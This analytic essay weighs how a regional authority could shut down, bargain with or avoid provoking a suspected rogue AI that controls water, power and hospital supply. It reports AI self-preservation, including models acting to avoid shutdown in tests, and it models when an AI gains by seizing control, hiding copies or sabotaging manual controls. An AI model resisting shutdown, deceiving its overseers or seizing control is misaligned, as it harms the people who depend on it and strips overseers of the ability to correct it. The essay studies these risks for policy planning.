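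The responsibility to protect provides no way around the veto, and it may not apply here. The four crimes it covers need human perpetrators, so a hidden software fault or a badly chosen goal wouldn't qualify, even if it killed thousands. That could change if regional officials learned that the system was depriving the district of medicine and deliberately let it continue. In 2008, when Myanmar's rulers obstructed aid after Cyclone Nargis, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the responsibility to protect. Other governments resisted, largely because the 2005 text doesn't cover natural disasters. They could make the same objection about a malfunctioning AI.

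Some people argue that states may intervene without the Council's authorisation when the suffering is bad enough. The main precedent is Kosovo, where NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its violence against Kosovo Albanians. The Council had not authorised the bombing, but a draft resolution condemning it got only three votes, and an independent commission later called the intervention illegal but legitimate. Most NATO governments avoided claiming a general legal right to intervene this way, and in 2000 the Group of 77, then 133 developing countries, rejected such a right.

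Libya is the precedent for using force with the UN Security Council's authorisation. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had turned the protection of civilians into regime change, and they later vetoed several resolutions on Syria.

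When the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, it acted on a forecast, much as it would have to with a suspected AI. In 2016 the British House of Commons' Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the available evidence hadn't supported the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. A Council vote can make an intervention lawful even if the suspicion behind it is wrong. Libya is also a reason to draft a mandate narrowly. A resolution about the regional system could authorise a 30-day suspension, name the data centre, and require a new vote before anyone erased anything.

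### A data centre that serves hospitals

If the outside state uses armed force against the host, the law of armed conflict applies, whether or not the attack was lawful. Lawyers had to apply this law to data centres in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, perhaps by a drone that hit nearby. Inverarity (2026) reports in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* that the services of banks and payment firms were disrupted, and that the region's leading taxi and delivery platform took 48 hours to restore its services fully.

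Attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and that destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. A data centre that trains or runs military AI can qualify.

The regional system is probably not a lawful target, because it runs pumps, substations and payments, and giving a district less than its share doesn't contribute to anyone's military action. The outside state could reply that the AI is itself the enemy and the data centre is its weapon, but it is legally unsettled whether an armed group can have no human members. If the host's army rented servers in the same building, the building might become a lawful target for reasons unrelated to the deaths.

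Suspicion is not enough to justify an attack here either, because the prevailing view is that attackers must treat an object as civilian when they are in doubt. Iranian state television claimed that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that the law doesn't allow anyone to strike a site in order to find out what it is used for. This may be hard to find out beforehand, because cloud providers deliberately keep outsiders from seeing which work runs where.

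But the law doesn't require certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a continuum, and say the acceptable amount depends partly on the value of the attack, its chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is mistaken. The suspicion threshold uses similar quantities, but it can justify a shutdown at a suspicion of only 1.4%, whereas few military lawyers would accept an attack on a building that was almost certainly civilian.

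Even if the data centre qualifies as a military objective, attacking it is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that the civilian servers inside such a building don't count separately in this comparison, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that they do. On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths elsewhere, including those caused by the loss of critical medical services. The 4,000 people who might die in a shutdown would therefore count. Disruption to bank payments wouldn't count unless it led to something like severe hunger.

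It is less clear what military advantage would be weighed against the harm to civilians. Military advantage means hindering an enemy's operations or helping one's own, and saving residents from a faulty water system does neither. Any advantage also shrinks if the AI has copies elsewhere. A strike that cut off the hospitals and left a second copy running in another country would be very hard to justify.

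The attacker must also take feasible precautions, which could mean hacking particular servers to disable them, or attacking only part of the building. Vermeer's preference for cutting power to known data centres over using an electromagnetic pulse is consistent with this requirement.

Lawyers disagreed about the Iranian strikes. Klonowska and Schmitt thought there was too little public information for a definitive judgment. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the strikes likely war crimes. An outside state that struck the regional system's data centre should expect at least as much dispute, because its target would be less closely connected to the military.

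### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Powerful states may act before settling whether the law allows it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a situation in which any state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

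The sabotage could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The three say they aren't advocating such attacks. They think states already have the means and motive to carry them out, a situation they compare to nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, and that governments should make it safer. They propose agreed escalation ladders, inspections, and building data centres far from cities. A remote site would protect neighbours from a missile, but the four million people whose water the machines controlled could still lose their supply.

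Critics doubt the part of this that predicts how governments will behave. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. American officials might notice China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it by mistake. They could also miss a real advance if it came from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025. A government that expects to be attacked also has a reason to attack first.

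Other critics question whether the threat would deter anyone. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a sabotage regime probably safer than an international arms race if each side can see and reach the other's projects, but warns that someone could still build a dangerous AI.

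Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that sabotage can slow a rival even if it doesn't stop it, and that early, mild sabotage lets both sides learn where the limits are. They also cite projections that self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

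The reply about escalation is reasonable as strategy, but the reply about timing weakens any claim of self-defence. A state with months to respond has time to deliberate, so it fails Webster's test.

States may try sabotage even if the law doesn't permit it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and they expect norms to shift towards accepting sabotage. But the Charter requires an armed attack before a state can use force in self-defence, and Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent one. They were considering AI development in general, and a project about to disable a rival's nuclear weapons would be a harder case. Under current law, some low-level covert sabotage may be lawful, but missile strikes almost certainly aren't.

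The regional system isn't a bid for world dominance, so MAIM gives the outside state little reason to attack it. An attack could also start a war. If the risk of a war that kills 50,000 people is 10%, that adds 5,000 expected deaths to the 4,000 from the shutdown and raises the suspicion threshold from 1.4% to 3.2%. If foreign attackers know the machines less well and succeed only half the time, the threshold rises to 9%.

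Some strategists prefer to make such attacks less tempting. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders may attack because they believe otherwise. He describes three ways to dissuade them: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance such as inspections or shared technology. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

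In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that a country can survive falling behind. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In the regional case, resilience would mean that the home state has manual controls that work. It could then cut the foreign data centre's links to its pumps without asking another country to attack the data centre.

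## Negotiating with the system

Officials who doubt that they could stop the system by force, for example by cutting cables or bombing data centres, could instead offer it something in return for restraint. Governments often bargain with enemies they neither trust nor control, and political scientists have studied why such bargaining fails.

### Why a deal usually exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting causes losses on both sides. Both know this beforehand, so they should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

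Suppose two sides might fight, and the first would win with probability w. Fighting would harm the first side by a and the second by b, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. The first side should accept any share above w − a, and the second should accept any split that gives the first less than w + b. The range of deals both should accept is a + b wide, so it grows as fighting becomes more harmful.

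In the regional case, the authority and the system both want control of the region's services. Suppose a shutdown has an 80% chance of working, and each side would lose 10% of the value at stake by fighting. The authority should then accept any deal that gives it more than 70% of the control, and the system should accept any deal that gives it more than 10%.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. He compares leaders who do to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, but nobody knows whether a rogue AI would be like that. A system with copies elsewhere might also lose very little in a fight, and would then accept fewer deals.

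If a deal nearly always exists, something else must explain why wars happen, and Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by lying about them. If both people in his example are sure they would win, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both. Likewise, suppose the regional system has a hidden copy and so expects a shutdown to have only a 30% chance of working. It wants 60% of the control, while the authority still wants 70%. The system could reveal the copy to prove its strength, but officials would then look for it.

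The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it later. Fearon thinks this is why states fight preventive wars. A state in decline may attack a rising rival because the rival can't make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength.

Fearon is less persuaded that some stakes, such as which prince gets a throne, are indivisible. The parties can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that even when stakes are indivisible, there are deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Officials could compromise on a system's survival, which might look indivisible, by letting it run only some services or run for a fixed period.

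### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people and AI systems. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, the police and courts will back the owner, and a system that can plan will expect this.

One model treats the conflict as a game in which people and the AI each either attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

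| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against an opponent that holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing against one that attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and Salib and Goldstein admit that other payoffs would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

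Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right, an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500 when people exploit it, and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But this peace is fragile. If exploiting the AI yielded a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give it more than 1,000 to make it obey, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

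The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything it gains from the right makes people worse off. It would have the same reason to doubt a simple promise from the regional authority never to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can. A buyer and seller who can't rely on a court also face a small prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. A court that penalizes cheating removes this temptation. An AI could then sell people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use on its own goals. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and over many years the gains could far exceed what either would get by attacking.

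Suppose we add to the table the value of years of peaceful trade, worth more than 2,000 to each side. Holding back is then worth more than 5,000 to a side whose opponent also holds back, so neither gains by attacking first. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect peace, so it helps much less in a region where officials are already debating termination and the system can read the minutes of their meetings.

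The region's system receives electricity and computers in return for running the pumps, and people are dying anyway. Salib and Goldstein could argue that this exchange isn't trade, because the system owns nothing and can't make the authority keep a bargain. Their proposal would also need new national laws, so the authority couldn't adopt it during a crisis.

The argument for negotiating covers only systems of moderate power. People can switch off a weak system, and a very strong one may need nothing from them. The regional system seems to be in between, because it could kill many people but probably still depends on human crews to maintain its machines.

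### When an AI would gain by fighting

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the AI's side in more detail. The AI earns a reward r in each period it runs. It values a reward one period later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means it is patient. In each period, people shut it down for good with probability s.

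If the AI cooperates, its expected reward is r / (1 − γ(1 − s)). If it seizes control, it pays a one-off cost C and is then safe from shutdown, which is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. Its incentive to fight is the difference:

**Δ = γr / (1 − γ) − C − r / (1 − γ(1 − s))**

For a patient AI with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per period, and a reward of 1 per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the reward lost in the fight. The AI therefore gains by fighting unless it would lose at least 49 periods of reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, losing about four periods of reward is enough to deter it.

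Saklakov concludes that peaceful coexistence is possible only if Δ is negative, meaning the AI would be worse off if it fought. If Δ is zero or positive, people who understand the AI's incentives will try to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. A well-aligned AI would have a negative Δ because it would count harm to people as an enormous loss. But people might attack even that AI if they couldn't tell it was aligned.

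Two of the model's assumptions may make conflict in the region look more likely than it is. Saklakov assumes that an AI that tries to seize control always succeeds. If failure left it with nothing, the patient AI in the example would need more than a 51% chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile, even if winning involved no losses. Saklakov also assumes that people do better by striking a hostile AI than by trusting it. On the earlier figures, this isn't true in the region if a shutdown works less than a third of the time.

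The formula also shows what the authority might gain by offering a deal. If it could credibly cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, a loss of about eight periods from fighting would be enough to deter the patient AI, down from 49. Salib and Goldstein's trade would raise the reward for cooperating. If trade roughly doubled that reward, and the AI would lose the increase by seizing control, it would have no reason to fight even if the fight itself caused it no loss.

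Nobody could put real numbers into this formula for the regional system. Saklakov warns that working out a complex AI's incentives may be computationally intractable, and officials don't know what the system values or how patient it is. The model is more useful for choosing what to offer than for predicting whether the system will accept.

### What each side could offer

| What changes hands | Who gives it | How the other side could check | Weakness |
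|---|---|---|---|
| Continued operation | Authority | The system is still running | A later government could end it |
| Computing time for the system's own goals | Authority | The system can use it | It may make the system stronger |
| A sealed copy instead of erasure | Authority | A trustee could hold the copy | A stopped system can't check |
| Release of a service | System | Crews run the service themselves | The system may keep hidden access |
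| A list of copies and planted faults | System | Engineers look for them | Nobody can tell whether the list is complete |

The authority's most valuable demand would probably be that the system give up control of services. If crews run hospital supply by hand for a month, officials don't have to rely on the system's reports about it. A promise to stop harming the district is worth much less while the system still compiles the death figures.

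Most work on deals with AI concerns a milder case, in which a company suspects that its own model is hiding something. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer such a model money or computing power in exchange for honest work or evidence of its misbehaviour. The reasoning is that a model that could try to seize power but is unsure of success might prefer a deal. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks it doesn't matter whether a model has inner experiences, as long as it responds to incentives.

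Researchers have run at least one small test of negotiating with an AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that a model will sometimes use an honest alternative to deception when it has one. It provides very little evidence about how a system that already holds power over people would respond to being asked to give it up.

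A system might also refuse a genuine offer because it has good reason to suspect a trick. Researchers often put models in invented situations to test whether they misbehave, and a developer has an incentive to trick a misaligned model into confessing. Transformer reports that Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that companies attach a credible honesty tag to real offers and compensate models they have deceived in tests. This would have to begin years before a crisis, because the regional authority couldn't build a reputation for honesty in the week it needed one.

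Officials would also need to know whether an agreement with one copy of the system would bind the others, since one copy may answer messages while others run the substations. During the Hugging Face break-in, some agents refused to take part while hundreds of others attacked. Before offering anything valuable, officials could test whether the copies would act together by asking for a small, simultaneous change in every service.

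Even a binding deal would help only if the system's choices were causing the deaths and an offer could change those choices. A system with a hidden software fault might accept every term and still cut the district's power, because extra computing time would not fix the fault.

### No court enforces the bargain

Salib and Goldstein concede that people and AIs couldn't prevent a conflict by signing a contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue. If an AI controlled only one region, courts elsewhere would survive a breach, but a judge can't make the system restore power to a hospital if nobody can control it.

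The authority could instead break the deal into pieces small enough that cheating on any one gains little. For example, the system might release one service to human crews in exchange for three more months of operation, then another on the same terms. If it stopped releasing services, the authority would have lost only a few months. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, repeated bargains for much the same reason.

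Once the system has released every service, the authority has little reason to keep it running. A system that foresees this might refuse to release the last service, and then perhaps the one before. The parties could avoid a fixed final step by leaving the system with a safe, useful job, such as forecasting demand. They could also put a sealed copy of the system and some money in a trust that a later government couldn't easily break up. Courts can enforce a trust against the authority, which would solve at least the problem of holding the authority to its promises.

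The authority doesn't control everyone who could act against the system. The company could withdraw its software, and the national government could order a shutdown under emergency powers. If the system expected either, the authority's promise would be worth little to it. The company and the national government would therefore also have to sign any serious offer, and each extra signatory makes a leak or a change of mind more likely.

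### The system may reopen the terms

If the system grows stronger, it could demand a better deal next year. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a Thucydides trap, in which a side that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack while it still can. Powell finds that bargaining can break down during large, rapid shifts in the balance of power. He also points to disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The pumps are a similar case because whoever controls them will be stronger in the next round of talks.

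Suppose officials are 90% sure that the system is rogue, and that any deal is certain to hold. On the earlier figures, if a shutdown has an 80% chance of working, they should accept a deal only if a rogue system would kill fewer than about 124,000 people under it. If the system strengthens its position until a shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, the limit rises to about 304,000. The system could then offer much worse terms, and officials would still have reason to accept them.

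The authority should care less about a generous first offer than about terms that improve its position. These might include working manual controls, regular drills, a limit on the system's computing power and a ban on retraining it without permission. The system would have good reason to resist such terms, and might want something lasting in return. If the system's power grew slowly, the parties could adjust the deal every few months, but a sudden jump would leave no time to do so.

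### The system may out-argue its counterparts

An official who spends weeks bargaining with a highly persuasive system may become convinced that it deserves more power. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length. The authority could therefore take the simple precaution of accepting only one short written message a day and giving its own experts time to check each claim.

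The human side could also separate its negotiators from its decision-makers. Before the talks began, a panel would write down the least it would accept, for example hospital supply under human control within 30 days. The negotiators could reject offers, but only the panel could accept one. Its members would see only the terms and the results of inspections, never the system's messages. They might miss a good argument or a clever compromise, but that risk seems acceptable when the system can generate arguments much faster than people can check them.

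Besides being persuasive, the system would know much more than the officials about the pumps, its copies and any sabotage it had prepared. On Fearon's account, this gap would give it a reason to bluff. If it claimed that it could destroy the transformers, engineers should inspect some of them before the authority conceded anything in exchange for a promise not to.

Officials also have their own interests. Fearon sets aside wars that suit leaders because others suffer the consequences, but a similar conflict of interest is a danger in the region. A shutdown that kills 4,000 people could end a minister's career, while a bad deal might kill more people slowly, after she has left office. She might therefore accept the deal without being persuaded that it is a good one.

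### Concessions may invite new threats

If the authority makes concessions to a system so that it stops harming people, that system or others may learn that harming people wins concessions. The closest human evidence comes from kidnapping. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler estimated that terrorists' success in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, they estimated an increase of 26% to 57%.

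In contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the American think tank New America, found no clear link between a Western country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. It also found that hostages from countries that refused concessions fared much worse.

Both findings could be right. Kidnappers may seize any foreigner they can reach and find out later which government will pay. If so, one country's ransom could increase the danger to everyone, while a country that refused to pay would make its own citizens little safer. Neither study was an experiment, though, and groups that win concessions may differ in other ways from groups that don't.

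AI systems differ greatly from kidnappers. A kidnapper may take a hostage to get a ransom, while the regional system may have begun harming people for reasons unrelated to payment. But news of a concession could easily reach other AI systems, since developers train new models on huge amounts of published text. Transformer warns of a similar problem with rewards for confession. If a company offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme in order to sell the evidence.

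The authority could reduce this danger by making concessions only in return for things of value, never for the withdrawal of a threat. It might publish a standing offer under which any system that accepts independent inspection and releases control of essential services is guaranteed a hearing before anyone can erase it. A system could accept this offer without hurting anyone first. One that threatened hospitals would get nothing extra, although officials would find this rule very hard to keep if the threat were credible and thousands of patients were at risk.

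### A deal or a shutdown in the regional case

Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that the regional system is rogue. Three independent alarms would raise that probability only to about 85%, so they would need a little more evidence, perhaps a threat from the system itself. The other figures are the same as before: 400,000 deaths if nobody stops a rogue system, 4,000 from a shutdown, and another 200,000 if the shutdown fails.

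Now suppose the system offers a deal that would cut the 400,000 deaths to 100,000 if it kept its word. It might release hospital supply and water but keep control of the grid. Let d be the probability that the deal holds, and assume for now that if it fails, officials do nothing else. The expected number of deaths is then

0.9 × [100,000d + 400,000(1 − d)] = 360,000 − 270,000d

Using the figures from the threshold formula, a shutdown with an 80% chance of working leads to 112,000 expected deaths, and the deal leads to fewer only if d is above about 0.92. If the shutdown has a 50% chance of working, expected deaths rise to 274,000, and the deal leads to fewer if d is above about 0.32.

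| Chance that the shutdown works (q) | Expected deaths from a shutdown | How likely the deal must be to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58,000 | No deal on these terms is good enough |
| 0.8 | 112,000 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 166,000 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 220,000 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 274,000 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 328,000 | 12% |

Even a deal certain to hold would lead to 90,000 expected deaths, only 22,000 fewer than a shutdown with an 80% chance of working. That leaves very little room for cheating. To have a 92% chance of lasting five years, the deal would need a better than 98% chance of surviving each year. If better terms cut the toll under a kept deal to 10,000, the deal would need only about a 71% chance of holding.

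The choice between shutdown and negotiation depends mainly on how reliable the shutdown is and how good the terms are, and less on the level of suspicion. With suspicion at 24%, the required probability for the original deal is about 0.88 when a shutdown works four times in five, and about 0.28 when it works half the time.

The system will probably be most willing to keep a deal when officials least need one. If a shutdown would very likely work, the system has a lot to lose by cheating, but officials could do well without its cooperation. If a shutdown would probably fail, officials need the deal much more, and the system has less reason to keep it. Officials who estimate q and d separately could easily miss this connection.

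The calculation also leaves out the option of negotiating first and shutting the system down later. Suppose that officials would notice a breach before it killed anyone, that a non-rogue system would keep the agreement, and that talks wouldn't make a later shutdown less likely to work. Negotiating first would then be slightly better than an immediate shutdown, even if a rogue system were certain to break the agreement, because officials would avoid shutting down a non-rogue one.

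But offering talks would tell the system that officials suspect it, and it could use the talks to prepare for a shutdown. If the chance of a successful shutdown fell from 80% to 70%, the deal would need a 71% chance of holding to be worth trying. A fall to 60% would raise this to 83%, and a fall to 50% would raise it to 88%. If officials noticed a breach only after many people had died, they would need even more confidence in the deal.

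The authority can benefit even from a deal that the system never meant to keep, depending on the order of concessions. Suppose the system releases hospital supply first, and that this cuts the extra deaths after a failed shutdown from 200,000 to 50,000. If the system then breaks the deal and officials respond with a shutdown that still works four times in five, a rogue system causes 94,000 expected deaths instead of 124,000. This gain requires that crews actually take over the hospitals' supplies before the authority gives the system anything valuable in return.

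The number of expected deaths isn't enough to determine whether officials may sign such a deal. Under the original terms, the authority would agree to let a rogue system kill 100,000 people and stay in charge of the grid. If most of those people lived in the district where the deaths began, the authority would in effect be sacrificing them to protect neighbouring districts. It should at least publish the terms and let the district decide whether to disconnect from the system and rely on human crews.

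## Acting without alerting or provoking the system

A shutdown or negotiation can fail if the system learns too early what officials suspect. The warning gives it time to prepare, for instance by sabotaging the manual controls. Provoking the system also gives it a reason to strike first, perhaps by cutting off hospitals before anyone reaches the data centre.

Officials can alert the system without provoking it, or the reverse. An inspector who asks to see a pharmacy's delivery books may alert the system but poses little threat to it. If a politician vows on television to destroy the system someday, that may well provoke it, even though the vow reveals nothing about the plan.

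The remedies also conflict. Secrecy helps officials avoid alerting the system, but to avoid provoking it they may have to reassure it, which means telling it something. A system that discovers a secret plan to erase it has more reason to attack than one that has known for years that officials would keep a copy of it.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the danger of provocation during the Cold War, in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and a book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

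Schelling asked whether this fear can make two rational sides fight when neither wants to. Suppose each side gets 1 if nobody attacks. A side that attacks by surprise gets h, its victim gets −h, and both get 0 if they attack at the same time. In Schelling's main example h is 0.5, so both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack.

Now let P be the probability that the other side attacks even though it would do better to hold back. Its leaders may be irrational, or somebody may send the order by mistake. A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. A side that attacks gets h with probability 1 − P and otherwise nothing. Holding back is better if

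(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

which simplifies to **P < 1 − h**. With h at 0.5, a side should hold back as long as the chance of an unreasonable attack is below 50%. At 20%, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At 60%, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2.

In this model, fear makes either both sides attack or neither, rather than building up gradually. If P is below the limit for both sides, and both know it, neither has a reason to attack out of fear, so neither has to worry that the other will. If P is above the limit for even one side, that side will attack, and the other will attack too because it can see this coming.

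Schelling uses alarm systems to show how fear can build up if a worried side becomes more likely to attack by mistake. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm may start a war. When one side seems more dangerous, the other makes its alarm more sensitive and so becomes more dangerous itself. Both sides could gain by agreeing on less sensitive alarms, but neither could easily check that the other had complied, because an alarm's sensitivity depends largely on private instructions for reading its signals.

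Something similar could happen in the region. Suppose officials see signs that the system is protecting itself and decide to act on weaker evidence, and the system responds by protecting itself further. A hot summer and some old cables could then lead to a fight between them.

Schelling's model covers only some rogue systems. A system that would rather seize control than live in peace will strike whether or not anyone provokes it, and a system that isn't rogue probably won't strike at all. Provocation matters for a system that would strike only because it expected a shutdown. Schelling also assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack unreasonably, but neither officials nor the system would know this.

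### Lowering the stakes

Schelling gives a more general rule for sides with different things to lose. Applied to the system, with P as the chance that officials will shut it down even if it holds back, the rule is that holding back is better if

P / (1 − P) < (peace − striking first) / (open fight − surprise shutdown)

Each term on the right is the value of that outcome to the system. The top of the fraction is what it loses by striking when it didn't need to, and the bottom is what it loses by failing to strike when it needed to. The table keeps Schelling's values for the other three outcomes and changes only how bad a surprise shutdown would be.

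| What the system expects from a surprise shutdown | Value to the system | Holding back is better if P is below |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, which it rates as very bad | −2 | 20% |
| The loss in Schelling's example | −0.5 | 50% |
| Suspension, with a copy that officials may restart | −0.1 | 83% |

These values are invented, but they show how choosing suspension over termination could make a first strike less likely. For that to happen, the system would have to believe that the copy will survive and care whether it does. If the system's goal is to keep water pressure high, a copy in a vault is of little use because it can't run the pumps from there.

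At least one developer, Anthropic, has already made a promise of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it said it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. One reason it gave is that some models have acted to avoid being shut down in tests. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

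Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and let it publish essays after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing this for every model.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights was written for the orderly retirement of products, and it would be a weak guarantee for a system that officials suspected of killing people. A government could order Anthropic to destroy a model, and the promise lasts only as long as the company. Preserving the weights also wouldn't preserve any records the system had built up while running a region. But a developer that keeps such a promise for years gives later systems some reason to believe it. The regional authority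 should make its own promise standing policy before anyone suspects the system, because a first promise made during the crisis would alert it.

Schelling also recommends making weapons less vulnerable. In the Old West, a gunfighter gained a big advantage by drawing first, but he would have gained none if both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim. Schelling concludes that the United States could benefit if Soviet missiles were safe from an American attack, since Soviet leaders would then have less reason to launch them early.

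The authority can't go that far, because it fears a system that is safe from shutdown. But it can protect a copy of the system without protecting the system's control of the pumps. It can also make the region less vulnerable by ensuring that crews can run the pumps by hand whatever the system does. The system would then gain little by striking first, and officials could take longer to check whether an alarm is false.

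A side may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. The regional authority could likewise require two keys to shut the system down and give one to a court. That might reassure the system, but it would make a surprise shutdown harder if the system turned out to be rogue.

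### When secrecy saves lives

Suppose officials can either shut the system down secretly or announce the shutdown date in advance. A secret shutdown kills 4,000 people and works four times in five. An announcement lets hospitals fill their fuel tanks and patients collect medicine, which cuts deaths to 1,000, but it also warns the system, so the shutdown works only half the time. As before, a rogue system kills 400,000 people if nobody stops it and another 200,000 if a shutdown fails.

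If p is the probability that the system is rogue, the expected numbers of deaths are:

- 400,000p if officials wait
- 1,000 + 300,000p if they announce the shutdown
- 4,000 + 120,000p if they act secretly

Waiting is best below a suspicion of 1%, announcing is best between 1% and about 1.7%, and secrecy is best above that.

| Chance that the system is rogue | Wait | Announce | Act secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
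| 0.5% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,600 |
| 1.3% | 5,200 | 4,900 | 5,600 |
| 1.8% (one alarm) | 7,100 | 6,300 | 6,100 |
| 24% (two independent alarms) | 98,000 | 74,500 | 33,400 |

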